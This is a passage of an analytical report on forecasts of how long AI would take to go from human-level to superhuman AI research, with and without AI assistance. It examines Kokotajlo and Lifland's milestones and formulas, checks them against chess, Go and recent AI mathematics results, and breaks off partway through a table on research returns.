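# From human-level to superhuman AI research: estimating how long the transition takes, with and without AI help

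## The question, the milestones and the two ways of counting time

Research on artificial intelligence consists largely of thinking, programming and running computations, so AI systems can take over parts of it. A system that took over all of it could help build a better system, which could help build a better one, and so on. Progress might then be far faster than human researchers have ever achieved. The idea goes back to the 1960s. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, quotes the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who in 1964 predicted an "intelligence explosion" once someone had built the first machine smarter than a human.

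Forecasters have since divided this process into stages and estimated how long each would take. One stage runs from an AI that does AI research as well as the best human researchers to an AI that does it far better than any of them. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that this stage would take 19 years if human researchers did the work without AI help, and about four months if the AIs did it. Their forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they later warned that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

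Few people make such forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Eli Lifland does much of its modeling. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own numbers for comparison. Tom Davidson and the research group Epoch AI have built economic models of the same process, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces much of the evidence under debate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the wider community as a small world, many of whose premises are hotly contested. In September 2026 the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, among others, signed a paper warning that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI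 μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026).

### How AI research proceeds

A researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, decides it is worth testing, writes the code, runs the experiment on the company's chips, reads the results and decides what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring experiments). They expect AIs to master implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and a program can check whether code works, while there is no quick test for whether an experiment was worth running.

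The loop contains smaller loops. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, most of a company's computing power goes into one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does perhaps one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to find bugs in its code. An idea that works in a tiny run gets a small one, then a larger one, and a few ideas end up in the big run. Coders who worked instantly would greatly shorten some of these steps but barely shorten others, since somebody would still have to wait for the experiments and interpret the results.

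That second skill is called research taste. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says taste includes everything involved in choosing better experiments and interpreting them, up to setting the overall direction of research. He treats it as a multiplier on experiments, so a researcher with five times the taste gets five times the value out of the same computing power. Taste matters so much in the forecasts because a company with unlimited coders and a fixed number of chips soon has more code than it can run, while better choices about what to run keep improving results for longer.

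AI systems improve for two broad reasons. Companies use more computing power ("compute"), and they use it more efficiently through better algorithms, data and training methods. The second is called software progress. Forecasters often combine the two into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles, even if the company buys no new chips. If the company also doubles its chips, effective compute quadruples.

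Kokotajlo and Lifland counted only software progress and held computing power fixed, because software improvements feed back faster. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design has to be manufactured first. They listed the missing growth in computing power as a limitation of the forecast. It is a real limitation, since companies would presumably keep buying chips during the months in question.

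### The milestones

The first milestone is the superhuman coder (SC). Kokotajlo and Lifland define a company as having one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's best coder. Coding does not include having ideas or ranking them. Speed refers to how long a task takes, not how fast the AI "thinks" or writes. The agents must also be versatile enough to achieve the same speedup over other top coders with different strengths.

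Lifland explained the test to Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, as whether the company would be indifferent between the AIs and a workforce made up of 30 copies of each of its human coders, with every copy sped up 30 times. This is easy to misread. Filan at first thought it described an AI that needs 30 copies at 30 times the speed just to equal an ordinary staff, which would be a rather low bar.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including selection, again 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents. The transition starts at this milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that the leading company in their scenario, the fictional OpenBrain, would own the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in 2027. With 5% of that it could run about 200,000 copies of the AI, which they estimated would be equivalent to 50,000 agents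 working at 30 times the pace of the best humans. That is about 30 times the research staff they expected OpenBrain to have, which implies a staff of roughly 1,700. The AIs would do the work of 1.5 million top researchers.

*Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* reports interviews in which five researchers from leading AI companies imagined a similar scenario, with 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. This also increases labor 900-fold, but the copies include average employees, while a SAR workforce consists entirely of researchers at the level of the best.

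Coding is part of research, so the SC cannot arrive after the SAR. The two could arrive together if coding turned out to be the last missing skill, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave that a 15% chance.

The automated median researcher is an AI as good at AI research as the median researcher at a leading AI company. The April 2025 forecast gives no separate date for it. Kokotajlo and Lifland used it to define the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is above the SAR by twice the gap between the automated median researcher and the SAR. The SIAR marks the end of the transition. It has to meet the same requirement of 30 times the speed and 30 times the number, so it differs from the SAR only in how good its work is.

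"Twice the gap" means twice in logarithms, and the difference is large. Suppose that the best researcher's taste is worth 3.25 times the median researcher's, the figure that Kokotajlo and Lifland took from a small survey of researchers. Going from the median to the best multiplies the value of the work by 3.25. Going twice that distance multiplies it by 3.25 twice over:

3.25 × 3.25 = 10.6

So a SIAR's taste is worth about 10 times the best researcher's, and about 34 times the median's. Ordinary subtraction would give something much tamer. The best researcher exceeds the median by 2.25 units; add twice that to 3.25 and the result is 7.75, which is only 2.4 times the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose logarithms because they think these fit the spread of ability among AI researchers better, with a few people far ahead of the rest. (One phrase in their definition speaks of "2 doublings more",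 which taken literally would put the SIAR at 13 times the best. Their own calculation squares the ratio.)

Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. If the best researcher were worth only twice the median, a SIAR would be 4 times as good as the best. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had settled on ratios of about 4 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which would make a SIAR 16 times as good. The threshold for a SIAR changed because the estimate of how much human researchers differ had changed, not because anyone had learned more about superhuman AI.

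The group had meanwhile restated the gap in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread. The procedure in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is to imagine an endless supply of researchers produced by the same process as the company's staff, for instance on parallel Earths, and find what share of them the AI would surpass. That share translates into a number of standard deviations above the median. If the company's best researcher is 3 above the median, a SIAR is 9 above it, a level that about one person in nine billion billion would reach if ability followed a bell curve. The two versions agree as long as each further standard deviation multiplies the value of the work by the same factor. One can ask people whether that looks right within the human range, but there are no researchers at 9 standard deviations for them to assess.

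Two further milestones concern general ability. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the "twice the gap" rule from AI research to every cognitive task, where the gap is between the median professional and the best one.

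### Human-only time

The human-only time is the number of years that human researchers at a company with a SAR would need to build a SIAR if they were forbidden to use the SAR for research. During that time, the company hires nobody and buys no chips, and it may not train any system with more computation than the SAR took. The researchers may still experiment on AI models, since that is their job, and may use them in fixed roles such as generating training data. But no AI may choose an experiment, code one or improve the training process.

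No company would behave like this, but forecasters start from the case because it splits one very hard question into two less hard ones: how much research separates the two milestones, and how fast the AIs would get through it. Forecasters who disagree can then tell whether they differ on how much research the SIAR requires or on how fast the AIs will work. There is also a record of what human researchers accomplish in a year or a decade, whereas nobody has yet seen a SAR at work.

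That record is a poor guide to the imaginary company, however, because real companies have added chips and staff throughout the period that anyone would want to extrapolate from. Kokotajlo and Lifland credited growth in training compute with about half of recent progress, so a year at the frozen company might bring half the progress of an ordinary recent year, and less once the easy discoveries ran out. With the same people and the same chips, each further step takes longer than the one before, which is a large part of why human-only times come out in decades. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask about the human-only years. An expert can say how much better her best colleague is, but she has never spent twenty years working with a fixed stock of chips toward a researcher ten times better than that colleague.

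### AI-assisted time

In the second case, the company uses its AIs, and the question is how many calendar months pass. The progress multiplier links the two cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined it by comparing a leading AI project that uses AI to speed up its research with the same project barred from doing so, where neither adds much computing power. If the barred project needs five weeks to make the software progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

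If the multiplier is constant, the time with AI help is the human-only time divided by the multiplier. In Lifland's example on AXRP, a gap that would take humans alone three years takes three fifths of a year with an AI that makes research go five times as fast. In a real transition, the AIs would get better along the way, so Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation in which the multiplier rises during the gap.

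The multiplier measures progress, not labor. A SAR workforce supplies 900 times the labor of the human staff, and more if one counts its higher average quality, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland put its multiplier at only 25 because all those researchers share the same chips. They also based the human side of the comparison on a projected staff rather than a company's actual one, which prevents a company from raising its multiplier by firing people.

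Dividing human-only years by the AI speedup is valid only because both sides of the comparison face the same problems. If AIs speed up research tenfold, they do in one month what human researchers would do in ten on the same problems. This does not mean that AI improves ten times as fast as it did in 2025, because the remaining discoveries will be harder. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI that would speed up today's research a million times would still make very little progress if algorithms were already close to the best possible. Human-only years already include this growing difficulty, so the division does not have to account for it again. The group's own companion forecast from 2025, on when the superhuman coder would arrive, treated a doubled multiplier as permanently doubling the rate of software improvement, which Lifland now calls wrong.

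AI-assisted time describes how fast the research could go if no one deliberately slowed it. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has explicitly stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies.

### How the choice of definition moves the answer

An AI system is rarely equally good at everything, and a SAR has to do the whole of a researcher's job. The date of the milestone therefore depends on whichever skill comes last, and by then the system may be much better than humans at the others. Lifland made the same point about coding on AXRP, saying that by the time an AI can fully replace a human, it is "probably much better than humans at most tasks". Taste can also be uneven. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports early results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans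 on taste problems that have checkable answers, although nobody considered Opus 5 a SAR.

Whether a lopsided SAR shortens the transition depends on which skill was the last to reach the required level. If that skill is peripheral and the system already has better research taste than any human, it has covered part of the distance to the SIAR on its first day as a SAR, and the estimate of 19 human-only years is too long. If taste came last, superhuman coding may help with speed, but nearly all of the distance that matters remains. Most of the modeling assumes something like the second case, which seems reasonable because it is much easier to train an AI on code than on judgment. The 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR reflects how bad people have been at guessing which skills will be hard for machines.

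In December 2025 the AI Futures Project dropped the requirement that a SAR be fast and run in large numbers. A SAR now only had to give a company research taste as good as if all its human researchers were as skilled as the best one, using 1% of the company's computing power, and be able to take over all the coding. An AI too expensive to run in tens of thousands of fast copies can meet this definition, so the transition starts earlier, when the AI workforce may be much smaller. The SIAR is still twice the human gap away, so the human-only time need not change much, but the calendar time may well grow because fewer or slower AIs have to do the work. The four-month figure from April 2025 is therefore not directly comparable with later estimates of "SAR to SIAR", which have a different starting point.

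In the group's current wording, which it calls a rough description, SAR is the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and leave the work to AIs than keep "a team of the best human researchers in the world with no AIs" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Because this compares AIs alone with humans alone, humans could still be of some use to a company that had passed that point. It also compares the AIs with the best researchers in the world, whereas the December 2025 version used the best in one project.

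*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the group's coding milestone, the automated coder, in much the same way. It arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The automated coder has replaced the superhuman coder in the group's headline forecasts.

Such choices differ from the percentages that companies publish. InfoCom reported in September 2026 that, by Anthropic's account, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development. That figure does not measure progress towards SAR. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, one researcher warned that the effect of automation could be much greater or much smaller than the share of working hours it replaces, and the last few tasks to be automated may determine how fast everything else goes.

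No company had reached a SAR by early December 2026. Lifland and colleagues expected one in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares most of their worries, replied in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a SAR in 2027 was below 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

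## Measuring the earlier jump, from a typical researcher to the best

Nobody has seen an AI overtake the best AI researchers, so there is no record of how long it takes to go from there to something far better. Forecasters therefore start with the earlier jump, from a typical researcher at a leading company to the best one. Both are real people, so their colleagues can say roughly how much more the best researcher gets out of an experiment, and forecasters can at least list what an AI would have to learn to make the jump. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is by definition twice that gap above the best human, so forecasters can scale up an estimate for the earlier jump.

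Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the earlier jump would take 5 years of human-only research. They use those 5 years as the starting point of the formula that gives 19 years for the later jump, so an error in the first estimate produces a larger error in the second.

To get the 5 years, they first estimated how long human researchers would need to turn a superhuman coder (SC) into a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They then added a little time, because an AI equal to the median researcher would probably arrive slightly before the superhuman coder.

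### What a superhuman coder might lack

This estimate again assumes the frozen company, with a fixed staff and fixed chips. The company owns a superhuman coder but may not use it for research. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possibilities for what the humans would have to do to turn the coder into a SAR. The intervals are meant to contain the true value with 80% probability.

| What separates the coder from the researcher | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
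|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that need no more computing power than the coder took | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that need more computing power | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A missing scientific idea | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

The coder might need nothing because skills learned from coding carry over to choosing experiments. Or perhaps a great engineer and a great scientist are equally good at making plans and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. Kokotajlo and Lifland also appeal to Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that many things people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa. Choosing experiments may be one of the things that are hard for people but easy for machines.

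A training environment is a set of tasks for an AI to practice on and a way to score its attempts. To teach research skills, a company might have the AI manage a team of coders who replicate a paper, or predict the result of an experiment before it runs. It might also ask an AI whose training data ends six months ago which lines of research have since succeeded. Scoring is difficult because nobody knows the right answer for many research tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this is also true of much coding. No automatic test establishes that a program does what the scientist who requested it wanted, and a company with a superhuman coder must have solved that problem somehow. If the same solution works for research, the humans only have to design, build and test the environments, which might take 1 to 4 years.

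The environments might also take a lot of computation to run. The AI may have to practice on projects that take a large team of agents the equivalent of years, while the coder practiced on projects of months. The frozen company isn't allowed to use more computation than it took to train the coder, so its researchers must first make training more efficient. If the new training needs eight times the computation and the researchers double efficiency every year and a half, they need four and a half years. They need longer if the doublings slow down, as they probably would with no new chips.

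The remaining possibility is that no amount of practice on better tasks would be enough. A research scientist learns a lot from a few experiments, and current training methods may be unable to produce that ability. Scoring research may also differ so much from scoring code that the method that worked for the coder fails. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that such a barrier would take years to overcome but not decades. Their example is the progress in game-playing programs from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which they say took about a decade. It took closer to six years. AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player in 2015, and EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, appeared in 2021. The example supports their guess somewhat better than they claimed, although the researchers had a growing supply of chips throughout, which the frozen company would not have.

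### From four cases to five years

Kokotajlo and Lifland combined the cases into a 15% chance of zero years and otherwise a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so the transition is as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it.

The 4-year estimate is easy to reproduce. Without the 15%, the 2-year case has a weight of 25 out of 85, or 29%, and the two 5-year cases share the other 71%. That mixture has a median of a little under 4 years and an 80% interval of roughly 1.4 to 12 or 13 years, so the upper end of the published range is slightly low. If the 15% is included, the median is about 3.4 years.

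The next gap is between the automated median researcher and the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the first superhuman coder to have weak research taste, around the 25th percentile of the company's staff, but to code so well that its work as a whole would be worth more than a median researcher's. They guessed that an AI worth the same as a median researcher would therefore have arrived zero to three calendar months earlier. They converted this into zero to three human-only years, reasoning that the coder makes research go five times as fast.

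That conversion is wrong. At five times human speed, three months of research equal 15 months of human work, and the AIs available before the coder would have been slower than that. Adding 1.5 years, the midpoint of zero to three, to the 3.4 gives about 5 years, the figure they adopted. With the corrected conversion, the sum is about 4 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the 5-year estimate an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The lower end is above zero, even though the coder might already be a SAR, because a SAR is by definition much better than the median researcher. A coder that starts with excellent taste is closer to being a SAR and further above the median researcher. In the simulation, they drew the time from median researcher to SAR separately from the time from coder to SAR, with a correlation of 0.8.

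The upper end, 25 years, is harder to explain. Their summary gives 10 years as the 90th percentile for getting from coder to SAR, but they use 20 when deriving the 5 years. Adding at most three years to 10 falls far short of 25, while adding a few to 20 comes close. The slow end of the range therefore depends on a number that contradicts their own table. This matters because the formula for the next jump lengthens the slow end far more than the middle.

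### How much of this is judgement

Practically all of the estimate, including the four probabilities, the time in each case and the extra zero to three years, is guesswork by two well-informed people, Lifland and Kokotajlo. For the speed-up from AI, they at least had surveys. Lifland explained on AXRP that Kokotajlo had ideas for some of the human-only years, which Lifland then extrapolated to the other milestones. They did not calculate how much harder each further improvement would be at this stage, but they tried to allow for it in their guesses.

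The guesses also depend on when the superhuman coder arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed March 2027, and argued that most obstacles big enough to prevent a SAR that year would have prevented the coder too. That is reasonable, but it means the estimate of 5 years assumes that AI progress has gone well. If the coder comes much later, something was probably harder than expected, and it might make the next step harder too.

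Spelling out the cases lets a skeptic change them. Suppose someone doubles the chance of a missing idea to 60%, taking the difference from the two cases about training environments, and expects the idea to take 20 years. The median time from coder to SAR then rises to around 11 years, about three times the original. Most of the disagreement about this jump is likely to be about the possibility of a missing idea.

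### Fields where AI has already crossed the human range

Direct tests of how well AIs choose experiments are recent and few, but AI has passed the best humans in other fields, and we can look up how long that took. The AI Futures Project's new model, introduced in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), bases the growth of research taste on how quickly AIs have moved through the human range on a variety of measures. Its forecast is less aggressive than the one from April 2025, mostly because of this input.

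AI Impacts (2020), a project that collects evidence about the pace of AI, found that AI took 3 years to cross the human range in image classification, over 30 in Go and around 50 in chess. The Go and chess figures start from beginners, whereas the median researcher at a leading AI company is already a professional. The 5 years therefore correspond only to the stretch from a typical professional player to the best in the world.

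Chess and Go players measure skill in Elo ratings. A player with a 200-point advantage wins about three quarters of the time, whether the ratings are 1,500 and 1,700 or 3,500 and 3,700. Equal rating gaps multiply the odds of winning by equal factors, so the scale is already logarithmic and the definition of a SIAR applies directly. A "SIAR of chess" would exceed the best human's rating by twice the gap between a typical professional and the best human.

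| Field | Typical professional to best human | Best human to twice that distance beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 12 years | about half the distance in 14 years |
| Go | 5 months | 10 months |
| Mathematics | about 14 months | began in autumn 2026 at the earliest; no scale to measure it |
| AI research, as forecast in April 2025 | 5 years, human-only | 19 years, human-only |

The times for the first three are calendar times, during which researchers had more and more computing power.

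#### Chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on a diagram by Hans Moravec to put a program at beginner level, a rating of about 800, in 1957. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts says programs overtook humans in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. The highest human rating is 2882, set in 2014 by Magnus Carlsen, who had the benefit of learning from chess programs.

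Chess professionals are rated about 2200. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program on a widely used rating list was rated 1631 in 1984. Programs gained about 1,270 points from then until 2006, or 58 a year. At that pace, programs would cover the 680 points between professional level and Carlsen's record in about 12 years.

After 2006, chess programs kept improving, a little more slowly. The best program was rated 3,558 in July 2020, again about 680 points above Carlsen. That lead is one gap, but a SIAR of chess would need two, or a rating of about 4,250. At the 2006 to 2020 pace, programs would reach that rating around 2035, nearly 30 years after they overtook humans. It is unclear whether chess allows such a rating, although AI Impacts knew of no upper bound. The distances are approximate because programs and people earned their ratings against different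 opponents.

Chess programmers also had ever faster computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50% of the gains to hardware and the rest to better algorithms, based on experiments with old and new versions of Stockfish. If that split also held in earlier decades, the 12 years of progress would have taken 17 to 24 years without faster computers. This is toward the top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range of 1 to 25.

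#### Go

Go programs took even longer to reach professional strength, and then passed the professionals in months. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968, beginner level to some time before 1987, and the level of the best humans to 2017. Google DeepMind (2017) rates Crazy Stone, a program that preceded AlphaGo, at about 1,900, far below any professional.

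DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives the two versions ratings of 3,144 and 3,739. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700. If the version that beat Fan Hui was about as good as an ordinary professional, AlphaGo took five months to go from that level to matching the best.

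Twice that gap above Ke Jie is a rating of about 4,800. A version called AlphaGo Master, with 4,858, beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, ten months after the match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero had reached 5,185 by October. (If one follows Grace and waits until 2017 to call AlphaGo the equal of the best human, the first stretch took over a year and the second hardly any time.)

The ratings above human level had to come from games between programs, because Master's 60 wins in 60 games against humans prove that it was much stronger than its opponents but not how much stronger. Anyone trying to confirm that an AI is a SIAR will have the same problem if they can compare it only with human researchers.

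Go is in some ways a better precedent than chess, because human researchers did the work without AI assistants and much of the gain demonstrably came from software. Silver and colleagues changed the design of the neural network in two ways and compared variants trained on the same data. Each change added about 600 rating points, slightly more than the gap between Ke Jie and the version that beat Fan Hui. The later versions also ran on 4 of Google's specialized chips, while the one that beat Lee Sedol used 48.

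But an AI can't practice research the way AlphaGo practiced Go. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move, and the rules determined the winner of every game. After 36 hours it was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Those hours cover only training, whereas human-only time counts the years people spent inventing the method. To get comparable practice at research, an AI would need to complete millions of experiments. Many would occupy chips for hours or days, and no rule would determine which had been worth running.

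Go also suggests that finding a missing idea can take much longer than 5 years. Programmers worked on the game for almost 50 years before anyone had a method that could beat a professional. The five months cover only the time after that method was found.

The two games agree better on the ratio between the jumps. In Go the second jump took twice as long as the first, and in chess it would take about 2.4 times as long if programs kept improving at the same pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the second jump takes almost four times as long as the first. Growing computing power may explain the difference, because it offset the rising difficulty in the games, while a frozen company would face that difficulty in full.

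#### Mathematics

Mathematics resembles AI research more than games do, since someone has to find a promising approach before there is anything to check. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of its six problems. Around the same time, mathematicians were testing Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on research problems, and had tried 67 by late May 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, equaled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results within months, which suggests that AlphaEvolve was at about the level of a competent professional, at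 least on problems that suited it.

Progress in 2026 was much faster. In January, a forecaster predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, the forecaster judged that the prediction had failed, though with some ambiguity (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). In May, an AI agent solved nine open problems from the large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). The same month, AI disproved an Erdős conjecture that had stood for 80 years (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*).

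AI then made progress on the most famous problems. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt in August in which Claude failed to prove it but raised the minimum share of zeros known to obey it, improving on a longstanding result. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, each worth $1 million. OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis on October 6. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced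 that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, in 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed every step.

The summer of 2025 and September 2026 are about 14 months apart, but both endpoints are debatable. An olympiad medal measures something different from research, and it is unclear how much of the later work to credit to the AI alone. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Alpöge is a very good mathematician, and his choosing the approach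 is the mathematical counterpart of research taste.

It is also too early to say that AI is far beyond the best mathematicians. Understanding AI also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and had shown it to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a human reached the same result at about the same time. But no human has matched the number of problems solved with AI. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing ones since September. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the paper that he had never expected to see even the weaker Riemann result in his lifetime, and that the full proof was several orders of magnitude more shocking. Mathematics has no Elo scale, however, so his reaction can't be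 converted into a multiple of the gap between a median and a top mathematician.

The checking program, Lean, makes mathematics easier for AI than most research. Lean can reject thousands of flawed arguments using little computing power, whereas running thousands of poor experiments would tie up the company's chips. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration in AI may be weaker on tasks whose correctness is hard to verify. AI research is probably between mathematics and those tasks, because experiments produce a score but take time and computing power, and a good score in a small experiment may not carry over to a large one.

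Finally, the human-only time would have been longer than 14 months. The companies added computing power throughout, and by then their researchers were using AI to build AI. If computing power supplied half the progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for recent years in general, the same progress would have taken about 28 months without new chips. If AI help had also doubled the pace of research, the human-only time would be 56 months, which is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5 years. But nobody has measured how much AI help sped up research on the mathematical systems. If it made research only 20% faster, the human-only time would be less than three years.

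## Extending the estimate beyond the best human researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland had listed what a superhuman coder might still lack, but they could not do the same for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because nobody knows what an AI far better than every human researcher would do differently. Instead, they extrapolated from the 5-year estimate for the earlier jump, using a rule for how quickly discoveries get harder.

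### The formula

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that skill among a leading company's researchers is lognormal, so each additional standard deviation multiplies the value of someone's work by the same factor. They also assume that each doubling of the research stock multiplies the AIs' skill by a fixed factor. The research stock is all the work people have done on AI software so far, counted in years at a fixed yearly rate. The gap from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is by definition twice the earlier gap, measured in logarithms.

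They put the stock at 10 years when the automated median researcher arrives. Five more years bring it to 15, so the stock has grown by a factor of 1.5 while skill has crossed one gap. The SIAR is two gaps further on, so the stock must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75

The researchers have already done 15 of those years, which leaves 18.75. If the earlier jump takes X years instead of 5, the formula is:

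years from SAR to SIAR = (10 + X) × [((10 + X) / 10)² − 1]

| X (years from median researcher to SAR) | Stock at SAR | Stock at SIAR | Years from SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 33.75 | 19 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 25 | 35 | 429 | 394 |

The ratio between the best researcher and the median one cancels out of the formula because it describes both jumps. Someone who thinks the best researcher is worth ten median ones also gets 19 years, as long as they still think X is 5. The arithmetic does not need the lognormal assumption either, which only allows one to restate the gaps in standard deviations. This helps because Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that the assumption holds for the lower half of the staff. Companies do not hire people below a certain standard, and salaries suggest that the weakest researcher is much closer to the median than the best one is.

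Multiplying out the formula shows how an error in X spreads:

years from SAR to SIAR = 2X + 0.3X² + 0.01X³

When X is small, the first term dominates and the second jump takes about twice as long as the first. When X is very large, the cubed term dominates and doubling X multiplies the answer by nearly 8. The forecast's values are in between, where going from 5 to 10 roughly triples the answer. The 80% interval for X runs from 1 to 25 years, and the formula widens the ratio between its ends from 25 to 170. The formula gives an upper end of 394 years, but the published interval is 2.3 to 380 years, presumably because the simulation drew random samples.

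Both weak points in the estimate of X therefore matter more here than they did for the earlier jump. Correcting the conversion of calendar months into human-only years makes X about 4 years and reduces the 19 years to 13. If the slow end of X were 13 years, as the table of cases implies, the upper end of the interval would be about 100 years instead of 380.

Three FutureSearch forecasters, who assumed that a SAR would arrive in 2027, gave a combined median of 11.5 years with a range of 1.75 to 27. The formula yields 11.5 years when X is about 3.6, so their median was not far from Kokotajlo and Lifland's, and their fast end was also similar. Their slow end was lower than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 380 years by a factor of 14. Three people are too few to settle the question, but there is some reason to prefer their slow end. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 380 years from the formula, without separately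 judging whether it was plausible. The same kind of formula gave an upper end of one million years for the next jump, from SIAR to artificial superintelligence, and they called that figure probably too high.

### The returns to research

Economists who study research summarize its productivity in one number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time the research stock, meaning all the work ever done, doubles. If r is 2, doubling the stock makes the software four times as good. In general, quality is proportional to the stock raised to the power r.

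The formula does not include r, but each value of X implies one. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that going from the median researcher to the best speeds up progress about fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings. If X is 5, the stock grows from 10 to 15, or 0.58 doublings, and r is 2.3 / 0.58, or about 4. If X is 10, the stock doubles once and r is 2.3. They attribute the fivefold figure to their survey, whose median answers were 3.25 for research taste alone and 6.25 for all skills. With an X of 5, those answers would give an r of 2.9 and 4.5, respectively.

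Debates about an intelligence explosion usually treat r = 1 as the dividing line. When AIs do the research, better software supplies more or better researchers, so each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and progress slows if r is below 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, a lower r means the transition takes longer, but there is no threshold at 1.

It can mean a lot more years, though. Tom Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022, and by 2025 he had lowered it to 1.2. Suppose that one keeps the stock of 10 years and the fivefold step, and works backwards from r:

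| r | Years from median researcher to SAR | Years from SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|
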